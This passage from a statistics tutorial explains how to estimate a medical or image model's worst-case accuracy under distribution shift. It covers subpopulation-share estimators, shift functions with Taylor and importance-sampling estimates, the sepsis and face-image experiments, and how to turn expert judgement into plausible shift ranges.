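Subbaswamy and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, $\hat R_\alpha$ is approximately normal around the true worst-case loss, with an error that shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$. This requires the largest error in $\hat\mu$ for any kind of patient and the largest error in the threshold computed from $\hat\mu$ to both shrink faster than $N^{-1/3}$. Some neural networks meet the condition on $\hat\mu$. In the proof, the fraction of wrongly selected patients shrinks like $N^{-1/6}$, and multiplying this rate by $N^{-1/3}$ gives $N^{-1/2}$. If $\hat\mu$ doesn't converge to the truth at all, the worst-case estimate will generally be wrong too. If it converges too slowly, the estimate may still be right in large samples, but the interval may not be. A reviewer with one test set cannot directly check the rates.

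The 95% interval is $\hat R_\alpha \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation across patients of the bracketed terms. (The proof in the appendix writes $\alpha$ where the main text writes $1-\alpha$. Anyone who copies the formula from there without swapping them gets the wrong answer at every share except 0.5.)

A further condition is that error rates vary continuously around the threshold. This fails when $W$ takes only a few values. In group A, all 400 untested patients have an error rate exactly at the 5% threshold, so a cut-off keeps all of them or none, but the reviewer needs 150. Subbaswamy and colleagues break the ties by adding a random number between 0 and a small $\epsilon$ to each estimated error rate, which raises the worst-case loss by at most $\epsilon$. In the sepsis study, $\epsilon$ was 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point.

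For 1,000 cases in the invented hospital, the standard error can be worked out by hand if the size of each row is taken as known. With $p$ for a row's share of the patients, $w$ for its density ratio and $e$ for its error rate, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{\text{rows}} p\,w^2\,e(1-e).$$

With every $w$ equal to 1, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage points. In the worst half, it rises to 1.5 points, mainly because tested patients in A and untested patients in B count double. The worst-case accuracy is 83.5%, with a 95% interval from 80.6% to 86.4%. Breaking ties at random raises the standard error to 1.6 points because it discards the results of 500 patients whose rows are only partly selected.

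Estimating worst-case accuracy over a smaller share of patients takes more data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the variance scales with $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, which would quadruple it at a share of 0.5. For accuracy, the variance grows more slowly, roughly as $1/(1-\alpha)$, because the large weights apply only to the selected patients, who make up a share $1-\alpha$ of the total. In the example it rises by a factor of 2.3, partly because the selected patients also have higher error rates.

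In general, no method can avoid this growth in error. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which uses the same kind of tail average to protect subgroups when AI agents' software is updated, proves that every estimator has a worst-case error of at least order $1/\sqrt{(1-\alpha)N}$. A reviewer therefore needs about ten times as many patients to be as precise at a share of 0.05 as at 0.5.

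### Small groups with high loss

The correction fixes errors in the predicted losses of the patients the reviewer selected, but it can't add any the reviewer missed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition, and the model gets 12 of them wrong and makes 108 errors on the other 980. At a share of 0.02, the worst-case error is 60%. A heavily regularised method may miss such a small group and predict an error rate of about 12% for everyone. The reviewer would then select 20 patients roughly at random and get an estimate near 12%, with a 95% interval whose upper limit is about 26%, well below the true value of 60%.

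At a share of 0.5, the worst half consists of the 20 patients and 480 others and has an error rate of 13%. Missing the group therefore lowers the estimated error rate by only one percentage point. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn of this underestimation for small shares and say that avoiding it takes a large dataset.

Poor selection tends to make a model look safer than it is. As long as the selection has the right share at every value of $Z$, the corrected estimate is, apart from sampling error, the actual loss on a subpopulation the reviewer was allowed to choose, so it can't be higher than the worst case. A flat curve of accuracy against share may therefore mean only that the loss was hard to predict. Reviewers can fit several methods, with varying amounts of regularisation, and rely on whichever finds the subpopulation with the highest loss on held-out cases. They can also calculate the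 error rate directly for any small group that clinicians already worry about.

### The two-stage estimator of Li, Namkoong and Xia

Li, Namkoong and Xia independently studied the case with no fixed variables in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* (2021). They write $\alpha$ for the share itself, so $\alpha = 0.05$ means a share of 0.05. Their first estimator is the plug-in procedure with sample splitting. They fit a model on one half of the data to predict the loss from the chosen attributes, put its predictions for the other half into the dual formula, then swap the halves and average the two results. They use no correction term, but they prove error bounds for finite samples. One of these bounds depends on how well the first stage predicts losses on new cases rather than on the number of attributes. All the bounds grow as the share shrinks.

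In an expanded version under the same title, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) add a correction term that lets the first stage converge at the slower $N^{-1/3}$ rate. They also argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator is not debiased, because it treats the threshold $\eta$ as a separate estimated quantity, and they consider the accompanying proof wrong.

The objection to the estimator itself seems mistaken. With the true $\mu$, its expected value is

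$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{h\,(\mu-\eta)}{1-\alpha} + \eta\right].$$

Raising the threshold by a tiny amount lowers the first term by that amount, because a share $1-\alpha$ of patients is selected, and raises the second by the same amount. The patients who drop out of the selection had error rates equal to the threshold, so they contributed nothing. A small error in $\eta$ therefore has no first-order effect, provided the error rates vary continuously near the threshold. This doesn't show that every step of the published proof is correct. Li, Namkoong and Xia avoid the issue by choosing the threshold that minimises the dual formula on the evaluation fold itself, but their method cannot hold variables such as disease status fixed.

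They tested their two-stage estimator in a simulation that reversed the rule linking inputs to labels for the 5% of cases with the highest values of one input. They then looked for the worst 30% of the population by that input. The true worst-case hinge loss, which also penalises correct answers given by a small margin, was 0.647. As the sample size grew from 1,000 to 256,000, the average estimate over 40 repetitions at each size approached this value.

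They then compared four models that predict the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, on data from 4,788 patients. The attributes were all the patients' recorded features, and the loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose. At a share of 0.05, the worst-case error was up to six times the average for every model. At all shares, a plain linear regression did about as well for the worst-served patients as the more flexible methods did.

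Li, Namkoong and Xia's largest experiment tested four models that sorted satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. They estimated the worst-case loss on 11,483 images from before 2014, then checked the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. The loss was cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Three of the models had been pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, came from a model trained on images with captions.

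| Model | Earlier accuracy | Earlier loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the earlier images but the lowest accuracy on the later ones. The worst-case estimates favoured CLIP WiSE-FT, by a margin that grew at smaller subpopulation shares, and it did best on the later images. This is encouraging, although Li, Namkoong and Xia included that model because earlier research had already found it robust. The experiment also tests how well the method ranks models, not whether it gives a valid bound on accuracy. In Africa, DenseNet IRM had a lower loss than DenseNet ERM (4.46 against 5.41) but also a lower accuracy,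 so a reviewer with an accuracy requirement should apply the method to whether each answer is right or wrong instead of to the loss.

### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues used their method to examine how a sepsis model would perform if doctors changed how they order laboratory tests. The data covered 278,947 emergency-department encounters over four years at one hospital (Hospital A), where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. The researchers held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained two models on the rest. Both models used vital signs, age, sex, white blood cell count, lactate (a blood test that helps identify severe infection), and whether doctors had ordered each of the two laboratory tests.

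The *classical* model was an ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees. The *robust* model was a random forest trained to depend less on test-ordering habits. Its training weighted each patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of that patient's test orders, given disease status and demographics. This made test orders roughly unrelated to sepsis in the weighted data.

In the evaluation, $W$ was the set of test orders and $Z$ was disease status and demographics. As the share fell, the classical model's accuracy fell, and both the ordering rate and the proportion of tests that went to patients without sepsis rose in its worst subpopulation. The model used a test order as a sign of disease, so it did worse where doctors tested widely instead of selecting patients they suspected had sepsis. Even so, doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

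The study scored each model on its own worst subpopulation. The robust model's advantage grew as the subpopulation's share of the patients fell, and became statistically significant at shares of 0.1 and below. A share of 0.1 leaves only about 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, so the study could detect only fairly large differences between the models.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the classical model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness. The model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA on the model's worst subpopulations of every size. They conclude that the model is safe relative to standard care under various ordering patterns. The test is demanding because the patients were chosen to make the model fail, but it doesn't search for the patterns that matter most to this conclusion, those under which qSOFA is more accurate.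 For example, the error rates might be 20% for the model and 30% for qSOFA under the model's worst ordering pattern, but 15% and 10% under another pattern that the comparison doesn't examine. A reviewer can look for such a pattern by setting $\ell$ to the model's loss minus qSOFA's loss and estimating the worst case of the difference.

Accuracy is also a weak measure for a disease this rare. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right about 97.9% of patients at Hospital A. Since disease status is fixed, the model would be equally accurate in every subpopulation and so would look stable. The reviewer has to run the analysis on sepsis patients alone to find out whether a change in test orders causes missed cases. The evaluation set probably contained about 210 sepsis patients, and around 80 of them would remain at a share of 0.39.

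### Validation at a second hospital

The share of 0.39 comes from a comparison with Hospital B, which is in the same network and had data on 96,574 encounters. Its patients were similar in age to those at Hospital A, 39% were female compared with 42% at Hospital A, and 2.8% had sepsis. The main recorded difference was that doctors ordered lactate tests for 23% of patients at Hospital B and 11% at Hospital A. In the classical model's worst subpopulations, the ordering rate reached 23% at a share of 0.39, so Subbaswamy and colleagues expected accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than the worst-case estimate for that share. It was roughly equal to the estimate, well within the 95% interval, and lower than the accuracy at Hospital A.

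This is a real test on outside data, but matching the overall ordering rate doesn't show that Hospital B is in the uncertainty set. At a share of 0.39, the set allows no pattern of test orders to become more than $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$ times as common among patients with the same disease status and demographics. The overall rate of lactate tests rose by a factor of 2.1, but the rate could still have tripled among, say, young patients without sepsis, which would put Hospital B outside the set. The set also doesn't allow the higher rate of sepsis.

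Even if Hospital B does belong to the set, the estimate is only a lower bound on its accuracy, so the close match is probably partly luck. Doctors there had no reason to order tests in the pattern that was worst for this model. Other differences between the hospitals may also have lowered the accuracy.

One successful comparison is weak evidence of how often the bound would hold elsewhere. Even if the bound failed at 95% of hospitals, it would still hold at a randomly chosen one 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 randomly chosen hospitals without a failure. The study is still useful in a narrower way, because it shows that the estimated loss of accuracy was of a realistic size for a doubling of the ordering rate. A reviewer could detect that doubling at Hospital B without any labelled cases.

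### From a worst subpopulation to named groups

A worst subpopulation defined by dozens of variables is hard to describe to a clinician. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) extended the method with AFISP, which finds the worst subpopulation and then fits simple rules that distinguish its members from everyone else.

They tested the framework on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 encounters at five Johns Hopkins hospitals and 91 features, most of them other illnesses. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the 5% of patients the framework selected as worst. When the framework selected about 10% of patients or fewer, the AUROC fell below 0.944, the value for a simpler baseline model. Thirteen groups accounted for much of the poor performance. The worst group was the 562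 patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, for whom the AUROC was 0.81. Retraining with more patients from that group largely closed the gap. The framework selects patients by their expected loss and only then calculates the AUROC, so 0.919 is not a lower bound, and some other 5% of patients could have a lower AUROC.

The rules can miss groups. In 50 simulations with one planted bad group, AFISP found it 83% of the time, compared with 95% for Slice Finder, which checks every combination of two features. But Slice Finder becomes very slow with thousands of features, and it returned 748 overlapping groups on the hospital data.

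AFISP's published software calculates the corrected estimate and its 95% interval from two inputs, the loss on each case and the features that may shift. It has no option for fixed variables, so a reviewer would have to modify it to repeat the sepsis analysis. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers a related conditional shift, in which the frequency of each diagnosis changes within each data source but stays the same overall.

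When features are categorical, AFISP can select more patients than requested, so reviewers should also check how many it selects. The source code sets the threshold before it adds the random numbers meant to break ties, so every patient tied at the threshold is selected. In the invented hospital, if group and testing may both shift, a request for the worst 50% returns 60%, because all 300 tested patients in B are tied. The corrected estimate is still 18%, since the term with $\hat\eta$ subtracts the surplus, but the selected patients form a larger and less extreme group than the reviewer asked for. The software includes a plot of requested against actual shares, which shows the discrepancy.

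## Estimating accuracy when the shift is a change in a named quantity

Choosing a subpopulation share does not let the reviewer control the direction of a shift. Thams and colleagues simulate a hospital that tests 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. At any share below 0.27, the worst case for their diagnostic model is that doctors test only healthy patients, which is implausible. They propose limiting a shift parameter instead, such as the change in the log-odds of ordering a test.

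### Shift functions

Let $\eta(Z)$ be the log-odds that a doctor orders a test for a patient with fixed variables $Z$. A *shift function* $s(Z;\delta)$ adds an amount to these log-odds, so the new chance of a test is

$$P_\delta(W=1 \mid Z) = \sigma\big(\eta(Z) + s(Z;\delta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, and $s$ is zero when the shift parameter $\delta$ is zero. With $s = \delta$, everyone's log-odds move by the same amount. If $Z$ includes disease status $Y$, the reviewer can choose $s = \delta_0(1-Y) + \delta_1 Y$, which moves the log-odds by $\delta_0$ for healthy patients and $\delta_1$ for sick ones. The original log-odds $\eta(Z)$ can depend on $Z$ in any way, since only the change has to follow a formula.

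The table applies one $\delta$ to both groups in the invented hospital. Its last column contains the Taylor estimate, an approximation explained below.

| $\delta$ | A tested | B tested | Accuracy | Taylor estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3% | 17% | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| −1 | 8% | 36% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 65% | 92% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
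| 4 | 93% | 99% | 80.8% | 73.3% |

The direction matters here, because more testing costs several points of accuracy and less testing costs almost nothing.

Log-odds make changes in the rates of common and rare events easier to compare. Adding 10 percentage points to a rate of 60% is a modest change, but adding them to a rate of 0.01% makes the event a thousand times as common. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.7 in both cases. Statisticians who study treatment effects use the same shift. *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017) multiplies every patient's odds of treatment by a factor, written $e^\delta$ here. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) explains that this avoids a common difficulty with patients who are certain to get a treatment, or certain not to, because multiplying their odds doesn't change their probability of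 treatment.

Other kinds of variable need a more general definition. The distribution of $W$ given $Z$ is a *conditional exponential family* if it has the form

$$P(W \mid Z) = g(W)\,\exp\!\big(\eta(Z)^\top T(W) - h(\eta(Z))\big).$$

Here $T(W)$ is a numerical summary of $W$ (the *sufficient statistic*), $\eta(Z)$ is the *natural parameter* that controls how likely different values of $W$ are, $g$ is a fixed function, and $h$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A shift replaces $\eta(Z)$ with $\eta(Z) + s(Z;\delta)$. For a test order, $T(W) = W$ and $h(\eta) = \log(1+e^\eta)$. Every binary or categorical variable fits this form. Other variables, such as counts and continuous measurements, fit only if their distributions have this form, as normal, Poisson and gamma distributions do. If age is normally distributed, the reviewer can define $\delta$ as the number of standard deviations the mean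 age moves.

### The density ratio and importance sampling

For a test order with $s = \delta$, the density ratio follows from two probabilities. The chance that a patient gets a test changes from $e^{\eta}/(1+e^{\eta})$ to $e^{\eta+\delta}/(1+e^{\eta+\delta})$. The chance that the patient goes untested changes from $1/(1+e^{\eta})$ to $1/(1+e^{\eta+\delta})$. Dividing new by old in each case gives a single formula,

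$$w_\delta = e^{\delta W}\;\frac{1+e^{\eta(Z)}}{1+e^{\eta(Z)+\delta}} .$$

If several variables shift at once, the reviewer multiplies their ratios.

At $\delta = 1$ in the invented hospital, the ratios are 2.02 for tested and 0.74 for untested patients in A, and 1.34 and 0.49 in B. Weighted by these ratios, the 30, 20, 30 and 40 errors per 1,000 patients become 60.7, 14.9, 40.2 and 19.7. They add up to about 135, which gives the 86.5% accuracy in the table.

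Importance sampling averages $w_\delta\,\ell$ over the test cases. With known density ratios, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\delta$, though in practice the reviewer usually has to estimate $\eta$ first. The estimate's precision depends on how large the ratios get. For a test order, the ratio is at most 1 divided by the original probability of the observed decision, which is 5 for tested patients in A. With 1,000 patients and known row sizes, the standard error rises from 1.0 percentage points with no shift to 1.7 at $\delta = 2$, and it never exceeds 2.5.

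A normally distributed variable has no such ceiling. If $X$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mean moves by $\delta$, the density ratio is $\exp(\delta X - \delta^2/2)$. Thams and colleagues work out the variance for a simple case in which the loss is $X$ itself:

$$\mathrm{var}(\text{importance sampling}) = \frac{e^{\delta^2}(1+4\delta^2) - \delta^2}{n} .$$

This is about $13/n$ at $\delta = 1$ and $300{,}000/n$ at $\delta = 3$. In the paper's simulations, importance sampling estimates stayed close to the true loss when the log-odds of testing shifted but scattered widely when the mean age shifted.

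The variance somewhat overstates the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that an accurate estimate takes roughly $e^{D}$ cases, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the shifted distribution from the original. For the normal variable $D = \delta^2/2$, which gives about 90 cases at $\delta = 3$, 3,000 at $\delta = 4$ and 270,000 at $\delta = 5$. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the variance's overstatement to rare, very large density ratios, which dominate a variance but have less effect on an average of logarithms. The $e^{D}$ requirement is only the point at which the method starts to work. According to the same paper, the theorem's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of cases, so a precise estimate can take many more.

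### The Taylor estimate

Thams and colleagues' alternative approximates the loss near the test distribution by a quadratic function of $\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top \mathrm{SG}^1 + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top \mathrm{SG}^2\,\delta .$$

The *shift gradient* $\mathrm{SG}^1$ and the *shift Hessian* $\mathrm{SG}^2$ are the first and second derivatives of the expected loss with respect to $\delta$, taken at $\delta = 0$. They describe how the loss starts to change, but the reviewer can estimate them without any data from a shifted population. In an exponential family with $s = \delta$, the derivative of the log-probability at $\delta = 0$ is

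$$\epsilon = T(W) - \mathbb{E}[T(W)\mid Z],$$

the gap between a patient's value and the value expected given $Z$. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\ell\,\epsilon]$, which is an average covariance. For a single changing variable, the formulas are

$$\mathrm{SG}^1 = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\, T(W) \mid Z)\big], \qquad \mathrm{SG}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\, \epsilon\epsilon^\top \mid Z)\big].$$

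The reviewer fits one model to predict the loss from $Z$ and another to predict $T(W)$ from $Z$. The average product of the two models' residuals estimates the gradient. Squaring the residual of $T(W)$ before multiplying gives an estimate of the Hessian.

For a test order with probability $p$, the covariance in the gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in error rate between tested and untested patients. That is $0.16 \times 25 = 4$ percentage points in group A and $0.24 \times (-10) = -2.4$ in group B, an average of 0.8. The Hessian has an extra factor of $1-2p$ and comes to 1.44. The estimated error rate, in percent, is therefore

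$$12 + 0.8\,\delta + 0.72\,\delta^2 ,$$

which produces the last column of the table.

The approximation gets worse as the shift grows, because the loss does not keep curving at the same rate. Let $C(t)$ be the second-derivative matrix of the loss after a fraction $t$ of the shift, so that $C(0) = \mathrm{SG}^2$. Thams and colleagues bound the error by

$$\tfrac12\,\sup_{t\in[0,1]} \big\lVert C(t) - C(0)\big\rVert\;\lVert\delta\rVert^2 ,$$

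where the norm of the matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue. At $\delta = 2$ in the invented hospital the bound is 3.9 percentage points, while the actual error is 0.5. The bound is also hard to calculate in practice, because $C(t)$ depends on shifted populations and the reviewer would have to estimate it by reweighting. In some linear models with squared-error loss, the quadratic is exact for shifts of any size. It can't be exact for accuracy, which has to stay between 0 and 100%, unless the shift has no effect.

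In exchange, the Taylor estimate has much lower variance. In the normal example the variance is $(1+4\delta^2+\tfrac52\delta^4)/n$, or about $240/n$ at $\delta = 3$, compared with $300{,}000/n$ for importance sampling. The paper's appendix gives slightly larger figures because it uses $\mathbb{E}[\ell X^2]$ for the Hessian where the general theorem gives $\mathbb{E}[\ell(X^2-1)]$. The theorems are a safer starting point for an implementation, since the appendix has other errors. Its formulas for binary variables use a probability where they should use an indicator of the patient's group, and its density ratio for the face-image experiment is correct only for images that have the attribute.

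### Searching for the worst shift

To find the worst shift, the reviewer limits the length of $\delta$ to $\lambda$ and solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \lambda}\; \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top \mathrm{SG}^1 + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top \mathrm{SG}^2\,\delta .$$

Maximising this function within the limit is known as the *trust region problem*. Fast algorithms find the best answer even when the function curves upwards in some directions, which usually makes a maximum hard to find. They also work with any other single quadratic limit, so the reviewer can allow larger shifts in some quantities than in others. Algorithms that maximise the importance-sampling estimate are not guaranteed to find the best answer, because the estimate can have many separate peaks.

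Suppose the two groups in the invented hospital have separate parameters and $\lambda = 1$. The solution adds 0.92 to group A's log-odds and subtracts 0.38 from group B's. Doctors then test 39% of A and 51% of B, and the error rate rises to 14.8% in both the approximation and the exact calculation.

The length of $\delta$ depends on how the reviewer sets up the parameters. If they split group A into two halves with a parameter for each, adding 1 to the log-odds of everyone in A gives a length of $\sqrt2$ instead of 1, even though the resulting population is the same. A length limit of 2 is therefore very different with one parameter than with 31.

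### The face-image experiment

Thams and colleagues tested both methods on a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. (They say they do not endorse the task, but researchers often use it to study bias.) A generator trained on photographs of celebrities produced synthetic faces from nine attributes, including gender, age, baldness, glasses and lipstick. The distribution of gender stayed fixed, and the other eight attributes could shift. Each of the eight had one parameter for every combination of values of the attributes it depended on, for a total of 31 parameters.

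The experiment used 100 validation sets of 1,000 images, each standing in for a reviewer's test set. On every set, the researchers searched for the worst shift of length 2 or less, once with the Taylor approximation and once with importance sampling. They then generated new images from each shifted distribution to measure the true accuracy.

The model was 91.2% accurate before any shift. Its average accuracy fell to 87.4% under the shifts found by the Taylor search and to 88.9% under those found by importance sampling. The Taylor search found the worse shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for importance sampling.

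In the Taylor shift with the median accuracy, the proportion of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, the proportion of young men who were bald fell from 37.8% to 21.4%, and the proportion of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. The model apparently used baldness and lipstick as clues to gender, and the shift made them less reliable. None of 400 random shifts of the same length lowered the accuracy as much.

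The researchers repeated the experiment with larger limits. All the figures are averages over the 100 sets.

| Limit on the length of $\delta$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shift found by the Taylor search** | | | | | |
| True accuracy | 87.4% | 81.2% | 73.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Taylor estimate | 86.3% | 79.8% | 71.1% | 60.1% | 46.6% |
| Importance-sampling estimate | 86.3% | 79.5% | 71.5% | 65.8% | 62.5% |
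| **Shift found by importance sampling** | | | | | |
| True accuracy | 88.9% | 83.0% | 74.6% | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Importance-sampling estimate | 82.1% | 67.0% | 46.3% | 26.4% | 13.0% |

At a limit of 10, importance sampling estimates an accuracy of 13.0% under the shift it selects, but the true accuracy is 59.6%. Under the shift that the Taylor search selects, the importance sampling estimate is only 2.3 points too low.

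### Why the search overfits

An unbiased estimate is right on average for a shift chosen in advance. A search instead compares many shifts on the same 1,000 images and picks the one that looks worst, and that shift may look worst partly because it is bad and partly by chance. Chance contributes more when the estimates vary more. They can vary a lot at large values of $\delta$, where a few images can have very large density ratios because each ratio is a product of eight factors. For example, an image whose factors are all 2 has a weight of 256.

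The ratios can also mislead the search because they average 1 over the whole test distribution, but not necessarily over a sample. The search in the experiment looked for a low weighted average of correct answers, and it could lower that average by giving most of the sampled images small ratios, even without giving more weight to the ones the model got wrong. If the ratios average 0.2 in the sample, for instance, an estimated accuracy of 13% comes with an estimated error rate of 7% instead of 87%. This problem is called *propensity overfitting*, a name that *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) traces to Swaminathan and Joachims, who found that algorithms choosing decision rules from past data could maximise the sum of the weights instead of the reward. Thams and colleagues do not report the average ratios, so it is unclear how much of their gap it caused.

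The Taylor search is less exposed to both problems because the gradient and Hessian are averages that contain no density ratios. However, its quadratic approximation can be inaccurate. At a limit of 10, it estimates 46.6% accuracy for a shift whose true accuracy is 64.8%. Importance sampling doesn't need this approximation, and it works well on this shift because the Taylor search did not select it for extreme density ratios. Using the Taylor search to find the shift and importance sampling to estimate its accuracy was therefore the most reliable combination overall, with an average error of 1.1 to 2.3 points.

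Those remaining errors all make the model look worse than it is, probably because the same images were used for both search and scoring. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the standard remedy for the same problem in choosing treatment policies, which is to keep the outcomes used for scoring out of the search. A reviewer can search on one half of the test set and score the chosen shift on the other. Because the second half played no part in choosing the shift, an ordinary confidence interval applies if the density ratios are known. The reviewer should also check that the ratios average about 1 among patients with the same fixed variables. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) shows that an overall average of 1 isn't enough, since a search can still move weight between groups whose sizes should stay the same.

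Even a perfect score applies only to the shift that the search found. At a limit of 10, the combined method estimates 62.5%, but importance sampling found shifts within the same limit where accuracy was 59.6%, so the estimate is not a lower bound for the whole uncertainty set. For limits above 6, reviewers should run both searches and score both shifts on held-out cases. That threshold comes from one experiment with 31 parameters and may not hold in others.

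### When to name the quantity

Naming a quantity works best when the reviewer knows how the deployment population is likely to differ. When the variable is binary and the same $\delta$ applies to everyone, each value of $\delta$ corresponds to exactly one overall rate, so the reviewer can set the limit as a change in that rate, such as a fall in testing from 20% to 15%. Thams and colleagues suggest revising such limits with domain experts. The method also works when several quantities shift at once, such as patients' ages and test orders.

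A named shift also excludes many shifts that a limit on a general distance would allow. The formula for Kullback-Leibler divergence in *Entropic Projection Alignment* implies that a shift with a small $\delta$ has a divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^2$ times the average variance of $T(W)$ given $Z$. In the invented hospital, $\delta = 1$ gives a divergence of about 0.1. The worst joint shift of that size gave an error rate of about 28.7%, compared with 13.5% when the log-odds of testing rise by 1 for everyone. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds a similar gap in robust training when the Wasserstein limit is just large enough to include one named shift.

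Limiting the set of shifts can change which model a reviewer prefers. Thams and colleagues compare a model that uses age and laboratory tests with one that uses age alone. The age-only model performs equally well under any testing policy, so it looks safer if the policy can change without limit. But when the log-odds of testing can move by at most 1.5 in either direction, the model with tests has the lower worst-case loss. The age-only model is better only if testing falls substantially.

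If the reviewer can name the variables that will change but not how they will change, the subpopulation approach is safer. Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator includes policies that raise testing in one group and lower it in another, which a single $\delta$ excludes. Adding more parameters recovers some of this flexibility but makes the search more prone to overfitting. Subbaswamy and colleagues also provide a confidence interval for the worst case, which Thams and colleagues do not.

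Sometimes the reviewer doesn't need to search for a worst case. *PhysioTRACE* (2026), a stress test for models that read physiological signals, reweights held-out recordings to remove or reverse the association between the target and the recordings' origin. It keeps the overall frequency of each target value and each origin the same, so any drop in performance comes from the change in their association. If the reviewer specifies a few such shifts in advance, the estimate avoids the overfitting that comes from selecting a worst case.

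The approach works only if the reviewer has recorded the variables that change and chosen the right mechanism. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows the effect of a wrong choice, using a model that predicts which customers will leave. Reweighting estimated the model's performance accurately when the mix of customers changed. It did much worse when a data-processing fault gave the model incorrect activity records, because the customers' real behaviour had stayed the same. A method that altered the recorded values estimated the effect of the fault well but was inaccurate when behaviour actually changed. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) describes how to search over altered values within a Wasserstein limit.

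Data may also leave the mechanism uncertain. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear models in which several causal explanations fit the data equally well but imply different worst-case losses, and uses the largest of these losses. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses a class of causal models to represent the plausible test distributions for a decision policy.

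For images, reweighting also assumes that pictures with the same attributes look the same after the shift. This was true in the face experiment because one generator made all the images, but a new scanner would break the assumption. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) instead alters the images to imitate the new conditions and compares the results with tests on real data. For changes of scanner, this method correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every case. For models trained on patients of one recorded sex and tested on the other, it predicted the direction correctly in 83% of cases.

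## Getting a plausible range from domain experts

The limit on a shift comes from a *plausible range*, the shift sizes that domain experts think could occur in the intended deployment. For test ordering, these experts are people who know how doctors at other hospitals work. The reviewer asks them about rates because they can often say whether testing 40% of a group of patients would be normal, while hardly anyone can say whether a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.2 would be. The reviewer then converts their answers into shift sizes.

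### Why experts cannot judge a share or a divergence

The simulated hospital of Thams and colleagues, with testing rates of 27% for healthy patients and 73% for sick ones, shows how much a share can admit. If doctors test a proportion $p$ of a group, a share of $1-\alpha$ lets that proportion move anywhere between

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{p-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\; \frac{p}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

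Capping the density ratio of tested patients at $1/(1-\alpha)$ gives the upper limit, and applying the same cap to untested patients gives the lower limit. The diagnostic model does worst when doctors test as many healthy patients and as few sick ones as the share permits.

| Share | Healthy patients tested, at most | Sick patients tested, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 27% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 66% |
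| 0.5 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.27 | 100% | 0% |

A clinician who accepts a share of 0.5 has agreed, probably without realising it, that a hospital might test healthy patients more often than sick ones. Any share below 0.27 admits every possible testing policy. (One sentence in the appendix prints this condition as $\alpha < 0.27$, where it should have $1-\alpha$.)

A share also differs greatly between a rise and a fall in the same rate. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' sepsis study, the two hospitals' lactate testing rates were 11% and 23%. The table below shows the difference in both directions, assuming all patients are equally likely to get a test.

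| Unit | From 11% to 23% | From 23% to 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share that includes the change | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Change in log-odds | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Total variation | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Chi-square | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A clinician might well think that a hospital is as likely to halve its testing as to double it. A single share can't represent that opinion, because a share of 0.8 covers the halving but not the doubling.

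### Choosing a panel and asking about rates

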